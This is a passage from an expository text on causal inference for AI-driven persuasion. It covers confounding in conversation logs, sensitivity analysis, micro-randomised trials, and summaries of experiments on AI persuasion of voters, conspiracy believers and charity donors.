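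Results from Meta suggest that a score trained on logs can be badly misleading. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logs to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They describe what the classifier captures as an association, not a causal effect. They then used the classifier to score new versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 4,832 examples and compared the scores with the results of randomised experiments.

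In 113 comparisons from later experiments, the raw score gave a confident result in the wrong direction 31 times. A composite score that the researchers had calibrated against earlier experiments never did, but this calibration was possible only because Meta already had those experiments. Confounding may not explain all 31 errors, because the classifier predicted whether a user would return within six hours, while the experiments measured engagement over seven days.

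### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When there is no experiment and the log may be incomplete, the analyst can at least work out how much unrecorded confounding it would take to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. For a hidden trait that a person either has or lacks, and that changes the donation rate by the same amount after either message, the arithmetic is simple:

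$$\text{bias}=\gamma\,(p_1-p_0)$$

Here γ (gamma) is the difference in donation rates between people with and without the trait who have the same recorded history and get the same next message. The share of people with the trait is p₁ among those who got the guilt message and p₀ among those who got the fact. The estimated effect is the true effect plus this bias.

In the example with the hidden cue, receptiveness raises the donation rate from 20% to 80%, so γ is 60 points. Receptive people make up 40 of the 300 who got a guilt appeal (13.3%) and 60 of the 200 who got a fact (30%). The bias is 0.6 × (0.133 − 0.30) = −0.10, which accounts for all of the false 10-point harm.

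A real analyst would not know these numbers but could try a range of them. If receptiveness plausibly makes a difference of at most 60 points, and its share plausibly differs between the groups by at most 20 points, the bias is at most 12 points in either direction. The true effect of guilt would then be between −22 and +2 points, before allowing for chance, so the log alone could not rule out that guilt has no effect.

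Choosing the limits is difficult. Analysts often compare a hidden trait with a recorded one, but this can understate how easily the hidden trait could explain a result. After the neutral opening, donation rates differ by 36 points between people who reply warmly and people who reply coldly. If the analyst assumed that a hidden trait was no stronger than this, the share of people with the trait would have to differ by 28 points between the groups being compared to explain the false harm. A difference of 17 points is enough because the actual trait is stronger than the reply that partly reveals it.

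The same arithmetic applies to Petrova and colleagues' donation data. When persuaders first appealed to guilt early, the donation rate was about 10 points lower than in conversations without guilt. Reluctance that lowered the donation rate by 60 points would explain this gap if it were 17 points more common among the targets who got early guilt appeals. If it lowered the rate by 30 points, it would need to be 34 points more common. Persuaders who had read even a couple of unenthusiastic replies could plausibly have produced the 17-point difference. Across all conversations with guilt, the gap is 23 points and the corresponding figures are 39 and 78 points, so a hidden trait could explain the gap alone only if it were both strong and very unevenly spread. But this gap includes late appeals, which persuaders could make only to people who had not yet agreed, so we should expect a large difference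 in reluctance.

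## Randomising the strategy for a whole conversation

Researchers who control an AI persuader can avoid this kind of hidden confounding by assigning its instructions at random. Suppose a charity tosses a coin for each target to decide whether its chatbot is told to appeal to guilt or to give facts. The difference in donation rates between the two groups then estimates the effect of the instruction, and researchers don't need to adjust for replies.

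The effect of the instruction includes everything that follows from it, such as the replies it provokes and the chatbot's answers to them. This may differ from the effect of guilt, because a chatbot with the guilt instruction may also write longer messages or ask fewer questions, and with some targets it may never mention guilt.

### Effects of instructions, messages and conversations

Fresh and Shin define several effects that a researcher might have in mind when asking what a conversation did. In the definitions below, a prime (′) marks the alternative:

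| Effect of | Definition | What the researcher would have to randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a condition | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | The condition |
| The policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | The persuader's instructions and settings |
| The opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | The opening |
| A message, given the history | E[Y(Hₜ, aₜ) − Y(Hₜ, aₜ′)] | The message at that turn |
| A feature, such as civility | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | The feature, separately from everything else that matters |
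| The realised conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | The whole transcript, including the target's replies |

The effect of assignment is the same as the effect of the policy if the condition consists only of the persuader's instructions. If a "civil" condition also has its own fixed opening line, the two effects differ, because the experiment estimates the combined effect of the instructions and the line. With human persuaders, the estimate also includes the effect of who the persuaders are. Fresh and Shin point out that each person carries out a script in their own way, and that the same words can mean something different coming from a trusted friend than from an opponent.

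A charity choosing between two chatbots needs to know the policy effect, but that effect is an average over very different conversations. Fresh and Shin note that two versions of a policy could have similar average effects while giving people very different experiences.

No experiment with free conversation can do what the last row of the table describes, because the target writes part of the transcript. In Fresh and Shin's example of the civil and uncivil chatbots, the therapist calmed the uncivil chatbot down and the troll provoked it. Some invented numbers show what happens if a researcher assigns the chatbot at random but then compares the resulting conversations.

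Suppose 100 calm people and 100 hostile people take part, and half of each group get the uncivil chatbot. Calm people rate their trust in democratic institutions at 70 out of 100 and hostile people rate theirs at 40, whatever the chatbot writes. Average trust is 55 with either chatbot, which correctly shows no effect. With the uncivil chatbot, 10 of the 50 calm people and 45 of the 50 hostile people have an uncivil conversation. With the civil chatbot, no calm people do, but 20 of the 50 hostile people do because they are rude themselves. Average trust is 44 after the 75 uncivil conversations and about 62 after the 125 civil ones, so incivility seems to lower trust by almost 18 points.

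Researchers sometimes drop participants whose conversations did not turn out as intended. Here that would leave 55 people who had an uncivil conversation with the uncivil chatbot and 80 who had a civil conversation with the civil one. Trust would average 45 in the first group and 59 in the second, which is still a false difference of about 13 points.

Fresh and Shin call such conversations endogenous, meaning that the target's own characteristics helped to produce them. They prove a similar result for single messages. Among conversations with the same history h, the difference in outcomes between people who received message a and people who received message a′ equals the causal effect plus

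$$\big(\mathrm{E}[Y(h,a)\mid A=a,H=h]-\mathrm{E}[Y(h,a)\mid H=h]\big)-\big(\mathrm{E}[Y(h,a')\mid A=a',H=h]-\mathrm{E}[Y(h,a')\mid H=h]\big)$$

Each large bracket compares people who received a message with everyone who had the same history. It is zero if the two groups would have responded to that message the same way on average. As with sequential ignorability, this holds for an AI persuader if h contains everything the model received, but it may not hold if h is only a rough summary, even when the instructions were randomised at the start.

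Fresh and Shin suggest a strong policy as a partial remedy, meaning one that keeps the persuader's messages close to the intended tone whatever the target writes. For example, a chatbot that stayed uncivil even with calm people would bring the actual incivility closer to what was assigned. Another partial remedy is to treat the assignment as an instrument for the tone of the conversation, which requires further assumptions.

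### Experiments on voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned which candidate the AI supported. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

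Among 2,306 Americans, those who talked to a pro-Harris AI and those who talked to a pro-Trump AI ended up about 3 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

The researchers also rated the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies. Politeness, factual arguments and responses to the participant's own concerns were associated with larger changes of mind. In the journal's published reviews of the manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one reviewer objected that observing which strategies the AI used gives only correlational evidence, and asked for an experiment that randomly assigned strategies. Two others pointed out that the AI had been instructed to be positive,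 respectful and fact-based, so this behaviour was unsurprising.

Both objections affect how to interpret the ratings. When every AI has much the same instructions, the remaining differences in strategy come from random wording, the candidate and topic, and what participants wrote. A participant who raises a specific worry about taxes gives the AI something specific to answer, and may also be more willing to reconsider than someone who writes only that they dislike the candidate.

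Lin and colleagues responded with "knock-out" experiments, in which they forbade the AI to use a strategy and measured how much less persuasive it became. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to an AI that had either its usual instructions or an instruction to avoid facts and evidence. With the usual instructions, the AI moved people 4.55 points towards Mark Carney when it supported him and 5.15 points towards Pierre Poilievre when it supported him. When told to avoid facts, it moved them 2.01 and 2.51 points. In Poland, with 2,118 participants, the AI moved people 5.24 points towards Rafał Trzaskowski and 5.17 towards Karol Nawrocki with the usual instructions, and 1.90 and 0.40 points when told to avoid facts.

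These are changes from before to after the conversation, and some people might have drifted towards one candidate anyway. Adding the figures for the two opposing AIs cancels out any such drift. In Canada, the total fell from about 9.7 points with the usual instructions to 4.5 when the AIs were told to avoid facts, and in Poland it fell from 10.4 to 2.3. The instruction to avoid facts therefore removed about half of the effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland.

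The evidence on votes is less consistent. In Canada, conversations with the pro-Poilievre AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with the usual instructions and by 2.5 points without facts. But the researchers found no significant difference between the instructions in their effect on votes for Carney or on first-round votes for either Polish candidate.

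In Poland, some participants talked to an AI that was instructed to use broadly appealing arguments instead of personalised ones. This did not significantly reduce persuasion, although personalisation had strongly predicted persuasion in the United States. Lin and colleagues write that the American association may not be causal, or that personalisation may matter more in the United States. The Polish result doesn't show which explanation is right, because personalisation was not strongly correlated with persuasion in Poland even under the usual instructions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation in the United States in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, and found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

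The no-facts instruction also told the AI to avoid rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, and to keep its points general. One reviewer called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" and asked to see what the AI had written. Lin and colleagues report that the AI mostly told stories instead. When the pro-Nawrocki AI avoided facts, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent, so its messages may have been off-putting and not just uninformative. The experiments show that this instruction makes an AI less persuasive, but some of the loss may come from vague or badly chosen stories rather than the lack of facts.

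### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used the same approach on a larger set of ingredients to find out why conversations with AI had substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories in earlier research. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100 before and after the AI argued against it.

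The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903 and used GPT-5.2. Each row below gives the average fall in belief and the difference from the standard dialogue in the same experiment, with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the researchers' model:

| Condition | People | Fall in belief | Difference from the standard dialogue |
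|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 | |
| AI informs instead of persuading (Just-the-Facts) | 127 | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI keeps its responses short (Concise) | 137 | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Participants know the AI's goal (Overt) | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate (Adversarial) | 131 | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
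| Statement omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Participants rate the belief before elaborating on it | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| AI avoids evidence and reasoning (No Facts) | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 | |
| One tailored message instead of a dialogue | 364 | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
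| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

Only the No Facts instruction clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, but in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points in that group. If belief would have fallen by the same amount in such a group in the first experiment, talking to the AI without facts reduced belief by only about 2.4 points.

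Costello and colleagues conclude that evidence and argument are necessary for a large effect and that the other ingredients are not. The others may still make some difference, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Telling participants about the AI's goal, for instance, could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points. The researchers also did not test the ingredients in combination, so a friendly tone and a long conversation might each be unnecessary only when the other is present.

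The single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the dialogue, so most of the change in belief happened even when the participant could not reply. However, the AI had read the participant's reasons before writing the message, so it was still responding to that person.

Dropout could have distorted the second experiment. About 5% of people left after starting the standard dialogue, compared with 1% in the single-message group and 2% in the unrelated dialogue. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 26 people who had left, assuming that their beliefs had not changed. The effects were almost the same, at 12.5 points for the standard dialogue and 10.3 for the single message, both compared with the unrelated dialogue.

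### When the randomised groups and the coded content disagree

Costello and colleagues also had a model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 strategies, which they combined into five groups. Holding the condition and the other groups fixed, they found that each additional standard deviation of facts and evidence went with a 4.9-point fall in belief. The fall was 3.2 points for citing sources and experts, and close to zero for rapport, stories, and appeals to harm and empathy.

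The two kinds of evidence are consistent on rapport. The Just-the-Facts instruction reduced rapport by 1.4 standard deviations and the Concise instruction by 1.1, and neither made the AI detectably less persuasive. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that facts help, but they give different estimates of how much. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of the difference between No Facts and the standard dialogue ran through each group of strategies. The estimate for facts and evidence was 11.1 points, more than the whole 7.2-point difference between the randomised groups.

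Both figures can be right only if the No Facts instruction made the AI several points more persuasive in some other way, and none of the coded strategies would explain such a gain. More likely, the association overstates the effect of facts. Participants gave their reasons before the AI's first message, so those with a specific, checkable reason probably received a more specific rebuttal, and they may have been easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues say that their analysis of individual claims has a weaker causal basis than their experimental comparisons, and the same is true of this association.

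The coding helps show what the instructions changed. Under No Facts, the AI made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. It also told far more stories and used more analogies, and 91% of its first messages asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Costello and colleagues accept that the instruction removed several features at once, including facts, citations and precision.

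### The same instruction given to different models

If a strategy has an effect of its own, it should work in roughly the same way whichever model uses it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The AI argued about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model, and randomly assigned that model either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to persuade with information. The information prompt came from Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who had found it the most persuasive of eight.

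The figures below show how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side, compared with people who did not talk to an AI:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| **November 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
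| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less so. The result for GPT is better supported, because the drop was large and appeared in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok in August were less than one point, and each figure had a standard error of more than one point, so the gains could easily be due to chance.

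A researcher would have concluded that information backfires after testing only GPT, but might have recommended it after testing only Claude. Averaged over the models, the two prompts were about equally persuasive. These estimates can all be right, because each compares an instruction with what that model does without it. GPT-5 with the plain prompt was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and the information prompt may have displaced an approach that was already persuasive. Newer models behave differently, so a prompt's effect may not carry over to them.

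The comparison also helps to explain why removing facts reduced persuasion so much in the other experiments, although adding them did little here. A model with a plain prompt already uses plenty of facts when it argues about policy, so removing nearly all of them could make it much less persuasive even if extra ones add nothing. The Concise condition fits this, since the AI made about a third fewer claims there and was no less persuasive. Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that forbidding facts may degrade a model's performance in general. Neither set of experiments rules this out.

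They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Each additional point on the five-point rating for calls to action was associated with a 0.38-point shift towards the AI's side on a five-point agreement scale. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, and arguing against the participant was associated with less attitude change (−0.33). These estimates hardly changed when they compared only conversations with the same model and prompt.

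This means the associations come from differences within each condition, where nothing was randomised, so confounding could still explain them. An AI has more reason to suggest signing a petition to someone who has just agreed with it, and more reason to argue with someone who keeps objecting. Both associations would then appear even if neither strategy had any effect. Chen and colleagues warn about this and say that a causal answer would require randomly assigning the strategies.

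### Separating a feature from the rest of the text

Even random assignment of strategies would leave a problem that Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. A message that contains more facts is usually longer, and it may also seem more expert or less friendly. If D is the feature of interest and B is everything else in the message that affects the outcome, the difference in outcomes between messages with D = d and messages with D = d′ equals the effect of the feature plus

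$$\big(\mathrm{E}[Y(d,B)\mid D=d]-\mathrm{E}[Y(d,B)]\big)-\big(\mathrm{E}[Y(d',B)\mid D=d']-\mathrm{E}[Y(d',B)]\big)$$

This is zero if B is unrelated to D. Randomly assigning whole messages does not make them unrelated, because choosing a message determines both.

Suppose one instruction produces conversations with 24 facts in 1,200 words, and another produces conversations with no facts in 600 words. Each fact lowers a false belief by 0.25 points, and each additional 100 words lowers it by 0.5 points because long answers seem more authoritative. The researcher finds a 9-point difference, of which 6 points come from the facts and 3 from the length. With only these two instructions, no analysis can separate the two effects.

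A third instruction that produced 24 facts in 600 words could separate the effect of facts from the effect of length. The Concise condition in *Just the Facts* comes fairly close. It cut the AI's output from 1,226 words to 588 per conversation but kept about two thirds of the claims, and belief fell at least as much. Length therefore probably explains little of the effect of facts in that experiment. But putting many facts into a short text may make it harder to read, and a researcher cannot write a new instruction for every feature that might matter.

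Kosuke Imai and Kentaro Nakamura proposed a statistical remedy in 2024. It uses a language model's internal representation, the long lists of numbers from which the model produces each text. The researcher has an open model write the texts, or reproduce existing ones, and saves these numbers. After randomly assigning the texts to readers and measuring the outcome, the researcher trains a neural network to condense the numbers into a summary of the features that affect the outcome, leaving out the feature under study. The researcher then compares texts that have similar summaries but differ in the feature under study. To limit how much the network's errors distort the estimate, the researcher fits the models on one part of the data and uses another part to estimate the feature's effect.

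This avoids having to list every other feature in advance, but it has several conditions:

- Readers must receive the texts at random.
- The saved numbers must fully determine the text, so the model cannot add random variation when it turns them into words.
- The text alone must determine whether the feature is present, and the researcher must be able to code it correctly.
- The feature must be separable from the others, meaning that it could change while they stayed the same.

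Separability is plausible for facts and length, because a long message can contain no facts. It is harder to defend for facts and precision, because a message can hardly become more factual without becoming more specific. The texts must also vary enough. If every factual message in the study is long and every other message is short, the method cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of length, however good the summary is.

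The method does not extend directly to conversations, because Imai and Nakamura designed it for texts that a researcher assigns to readers. In a conversation, the target's disposition confounds the effect of the AI's messages, and a representation of those messages does not record everything about the target who prompted them. Representing the whole transcript instead would not help, because it would hold the target's replies fixed and bring back post-treatment bias.

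A researcher could still apply the method to an opening message chosen at random from a fixed set. The single messages in *Just the Facts* would need further adjustment, because the AI wrote each one for a particular person. To apply the method to later messages, the researcher would first have to randomise what the AI sends at that point in the conversation.

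## Randomising single messages within a conversation

A persuader's later messages depend on the target's replies, so randomising the persuader's instructions at the start does not randomise those messages. Researchers can instead have software choose the next message at random partway through the conversation. Micro-randomised trials, which health researchers use mostly to test prompts from phone apps, repeatedly randomise what the same person receives.

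### How a micro-randomised trial works

*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) reanalyses a trial of Drink Less, an app that helps people cut down on alcohol. At 8 pm every day for 30 days, software randomly assigned each of 349 participants no notification (40% chance), a standard message (30%) or a message from a bank of new ones (30%). The outcome was whether the participant opened the app within an hour.

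Each evening was a decision point, a moment when the software randomly selects a treatment. It does so only if the participant is available, meaning that any of the options would be appropriate. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022) gives the example of a trial that randomises prompts for people trying to stop smoking but sends none while they are driving.

The randomisation probabilities may depend on the conversation history, but the researchers set them and so know them. Lin and Qian (2025) point out in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* that this guarantees positivity and sequential ignorability, which analysts of conversation logs usually have to assume.

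Researchers call the result they measure soon after each draw the proximal outcome, and the result at the end of the study the distal or final outcome. In a fundraising conversation, a decision point would be one of the chatbot's turns, the proximal outcome could be the target's next reply, and the final outcome would be the donation.

Choosing each message to a person at random prevents confounding both by traits that stay constant and by those that change during the conversation. According to *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education*, comparisons within a person remove the influence of constant traits, but not of those that change over time. Without randomisation, comparing a target's replies to guilt appeals with the same target's replies to facts would account for a lifelong dislike of charities, but not for irritation that grew during the chat and prompted the guilt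 appeals.

Participants in the Drink Less trial opened the app on only 3.6% of evenings without a notification. They were 3.62 times as likely to open it after a standard message and 3.27 times as likely after a new message, which gives rates of roughly 13% and 12%. The difference between the two messages was not significant, and Lin and Qian calculate that a trial would need 1,197 participants to detect a difference of that size reliably. Trials within conversations usually face this harder comparison between two messages, because a chatbot can seldom withhold a reply.

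### Trials that compare adaptive rules

Sequential multiple-assignment randomised trials also randomise people more than once, but researchers use them to build and compare rules for adapting a treatment. In an example from Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 400 smokers receive either a meditation app alone or the app with daily prompts. After two weeks, the researchers randomise those still smoking to either two online advice sessions or weekly sessions, and they measure smoking at six months. They can then compare rules such as "start with the app alone, and add weekly sessions for anyone still smoking".

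A charity could use this design to compare the donations produced by whole rules for its chatbot, such as "open with a fact, and use guilt if the reply is cold". A micro-randomised trial is better suited to estimating the effect of one guilt message at the moment the chatbot sends it. The designs overlap, and Fresh and Shin propose using the same kind of sequential randomisation to study individual messages rather than to find the best rule.

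### The causal excursion effect

The usual estimand in a micro-randomised trial is the causal excursion effect. When the proximal outcome comes before the next draw, the version in Lin and Qian is

$$\mathrm{CEE}_t(k)=\mathrm{E}\big[Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},k)\mid S_t,\,I_t=1\big]-\mathrm{E}\big[Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},0)\mid S_t,\,I_t=1\big]$$

Yₜ is the proximal outcome after decision point t, k is the message under study and 0 is the alternative. Āₜ₋₁ is all the treatments the software drew before t, and Iₜ = 1 means the person is available at t. Sₜ is any part of the history the researcher wants to divide the results by, such as the reason a target gave for refusing. If Sₜ is empty, the effect is an average over everyone available at t. For yes-or-no outcomes, the 2026 paper uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages instead of their difference.

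An "excursion" is a brief departure from the trial's own policy. Up to point t, people receive whatever the software drew, and then they get either k or the alternative. The effect is therefore an average over the histories that the trial produced. It is not the effect of sending k every time rather than never sending it.

The effect therefore depends on the probabilities the researchers chose. Suppose a first guilt message makes warm replies 5 percentage points less common, and a repeated one makes them 20 points less common. If the chatbot used guilt after 20% of first refusals, the average effect of guilt after the second refusal is −8 points. If it used guilt after 60%, the effect is −14 points, even though people react to each message the same way in both trials.

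### The next reply as an outcome

In a log, a reply to a guilt message may be cold because the persuader used guilt on someone who was already unreceptive. In the earlier example of a chatbot that could look up past donations, 24% of people replied warmly to guilt and 44% to a fact, although neither message affected the replies.

If a coin toss had chosen the message for the 500 people in that example, 100 of whom were receptive, each group of 250 would have contained about 50 receptive people. Since 80% of receptive people and 20% of the others replied warmly, about 32% of each group would have replied warmly, correctly showing no effect. The next reply is misleading as a covariate because holding it fixed selects different people after each message. Using it as an outcome avoids this problem because the researcher only compares it between randomised groups. The reply before the message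 can still serve as a covariate.

A reply's tone is only a rough guide to what the target thinks. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants in a persuasion study rated their support for a proposition after each message. Such ratings would measure changes of mind more directly, but answering the same question ten times may affect what people think. If researchers score the replies instead, the coder should not see which message preceded each reply.

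### A trial with psychotherapy students

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used the design in a five-week course. Twenty-five psychotherapy students held spoken practice conversations with patients simulated by a language model. After each conversation, software randomly assigned the student one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether students got feedback from an AI and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

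Students completed 171 practices and rated how valuable the practice had been on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.61 after reflection on the whole session without feedback, and 1.29 points higher (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29) after AI feedback combined with reflection on particular responses. Ratings after the other two activities did not differ detectably from those after whole-session reflection without feedback.

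Students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 practices. If an activity affected which students gave ratings, the 91 ratings do not come from comparable groups, even though the software assigned the activities at random. Students also completed the reflections on particular responses in only 16 of 88 sessions, so the 1.29 points estimate the effect of offering the activity rather than completing it.

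A software fault affected 48% of decision points in the two groups that were supposed to reflect on the whole session, and some of those students never saw the questions. Louie and colleagues treated these students as unavailable at those points. This is another problem, because availability should be determined before randomisation, and the fault could exclude students only after the software had assigned them to particular activities. When the researchers included these cases, the gain was 1.00 point (0.32 to 1.67), so the main finding does not depend on excluding them.

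The activity that students rated highest was also followed by a decline in one skill, the use of strong questions. In the next practice, an automatic classifier measured it at 0.129 below the reference level of 0.362 (interval for the difference −0.25 to −0.01). Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying other approaches. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared three activities with the reference on four skills. Either way, a high rating does not establish that students learned more.

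The trial randomised after the practice conversations, not between turns, so it cannot show what effect any single message had. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, a trial protocol, comes closer to randomising single messages. It randomises visitors twice within a single session on a mental health screening website, at points where people tend to leave.

### A turn-level trial of guilt against information

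A charity could test whether guilt or information works better after a target first refuses to donate. A classifier would check each reply as it arrived and flag the first refusal. The target would be eligible unless they had asked the chatbot to stop or had given a reason that would make guilt cruel, such as having just lost a job. The classifier would sometimes mistake hesitation for refusal. This would change who was in the trial but would not favour either message, because the message would be chosen at random after the reply was classified.

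The software would then choose guilt or information at random with equal probability, and a language model would write a message of that type to fit the conversation. In one arm of the study in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm similarly chose one of four types of daily exercise message, such as social comparison, and a language model then wrote the text using what the participant had written that day. The algorithm learned from earlier ratings, so the chance of each type changed over time. Fixed probabilities would be simpler to analyse.

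The charity might also include a neutral message, such as one asking whether the target would like to know anything else. Without a neutral message, a higher donation rate after information than after guilt could mean that information raises donations, that guilt lowers them, or both. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* plans to compare two kinds of persuasive reminder with a neutral one at each mealtime.

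After the randomised message, the chatbot would return to its usual policy. The estimand is what Fresh and Shin call a local message effect:

$$\mathrm{E}\big[Y(H_t,\text{guilt})-Y(H_t,\text{information})\mid Q_t=1\big]$$

Qₜ = 1 marks the targets who were eligible at that turn. The estimate is the donation rate among all those assigned a guilt message minus the rate among all those assigned an information message. If the model softened a guilt message or declined to write it, the target would stay in the guilt group. The comparison also solves a problem with late guilt messages in the donation corpus, because it includes only targets who have refused once and excludes those who agreed at the start.

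If the software randomises each conversation only once, this is an ordinary randomised trial that starts partway through the conversation. It becomes a micro-randomised trial if the software randomises again after each later refusal.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the donation rate from 30% to 25%, the charity would need about 1,250 eligible targets for each message. If 40% of conversations contained an eligible refusal, that would take about 6,250 conversations, six times as many as the donation corpus contains.

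The result would apply to people who refuse once and are still talking to this chatbot. It would not cover people who agree immediately, guilt in an opening message, or guilt from a human persuader. Randomising once, after the first refusal, would not establish what guilt does after the third. And because guilt messages differ from informative ones in other ways too, the trial would not show which part of the message mattered.

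### Messages that do not fit and targets who leave

A random draw can select a message that no sensible persuader would send. If a target refuses because he has just given to the same charity, telling him that children are going hungry while he hesitates will seem absurd, and his annoyance will make appeals to guilt look less effective. One solution is to write both messages before the draw and exclude the target if either would make no sense. This would keep the comparison fair, but the result would apply only to situations where both messages make sense.

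Fresh and Shin note that even when a message fits and is randomised, its meaning depends partly on the earlier conversation. The same guilt message might seem like an accusation to someone who cannot afford to give, but like an ordinary appeal to someone who has never heard of the charity. Researchers can estimate the effect separately for each reason for refusing, because targets give their reason before the message is randomly chosen.

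Such subgroup results should be interpreted cautiously. In the Drink Less trial, standard messages did better than new ones among participants in the lowest of three risk groups (p = 0.048), but there was no significant difference in the other two groups or overall. One significant result among three subgroups could easily be due to chance.

Some targets will leave without replying. Suppose 100 people get a guilt message, 100 get an information message, and 20 in each group reply warmly. The guilt message makes 30 people leave and the information message makes 10 leave, all of whom would otherwise have replied coldly. Among those who reply, 29% are warm after guilt (20 of 70) and 22% after information (20 of 90). Guilt seems to make replies warmer, but it has only made more of the people who would have replied coldly leave. Counting everyone, with departures treated as not warm, gives 20%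 for both messages. The researcher should also report departures separately, because they are themselves an effect of guilt.

People who leave after the first randomisation cannot take part in the second. The second randomisation still gives a fair comparison among those who remain, but the first message will have influenced who stayed.

### Final outcomes that many messages share

Each draw has its own next reply, but every draw in a conversation shares one donation. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines an effect for this situation:

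$$\tau(t)=\mathrm{E}\big[Y(D_t^{1})-Y(D_t^{0})\big]$$

Y is the final outcome. The policies D¹ₜ and D⁰ₜ both use the trial's usual probabilities for messages before and after point t. At point t, D¹ₜ always sends the message under study if the person is eligible, and D⁰ₜ never sends it. Researchers can estimate the effect by weighting, using the probabilities they set.

The distal effect therefore depends on later messages as well as earlier ones. Following one of Qian's examples, suppose that every target refuses twice and that the chatbot uses guilt after each refusal with probability p. One guilt message raises the donation rate by 4 percentage points, but two reduce the combined gain by 10 points because people feel harassed. The distal effect of either message is then 4 − 10p points. This would be a gain of 2 points in a trial that used guilt after 20% of refusals and a loss of 2 points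 in one that used it after 60%.

Both trials' estimates would be correct for their own policies. But a charity that read about the 2-point gain and began using guilt after every refusal would lower its donation rate by 2 points (4 + 4 − 10 = −2) compared with never using guilt. To choose between those two policies, it should randomise the whole policy or compare the people in the trial who got guilt both times with those who never did.

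A message can also affect the outcome by ending the conversation. If guilt makes people leave, they miss any later message that might have persuaded them. Qian's definition includes this loss, but the causal excursion effect on the next reply, which covers only the immediate result, leaves it out.

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a trial of phone prompts encouraging people to be more active, and found that earlier prompts had a stronger effect on long-term habits than later ones. Conversations are much shorter than the trial, so the same pattern may not hold, but researchers should not assume that the last message before a donation mattered most.

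Final outcomes also provide less data. A conversation with five draws gives up to five replies but only one donation, and the other four messages add to the random variation in that donation. Judging messages by the next reply alone would provide more data, but a message can make replies colder without reducing donations, as guilt does in the invented data where no message affects donations. If a coin toss chose the message for the 500 people who replied coldly to the neutral opening, 16% would reply warmly to guilt and 32% to a fact, while 32% of each group would donate.

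## Using assigned agents and prompts as instruments

Randomising single messages requires software that can intervene partway through a conversation. Many researchers can randomise only something earlier, such as a chatbot's prompt or which counsellor answers a request for help. To estimate the effect of a particular strategy, they can try using the prompt or the counsellor as an instrument. An instrument must change how often the strategy appears, share no causes with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the strategy.

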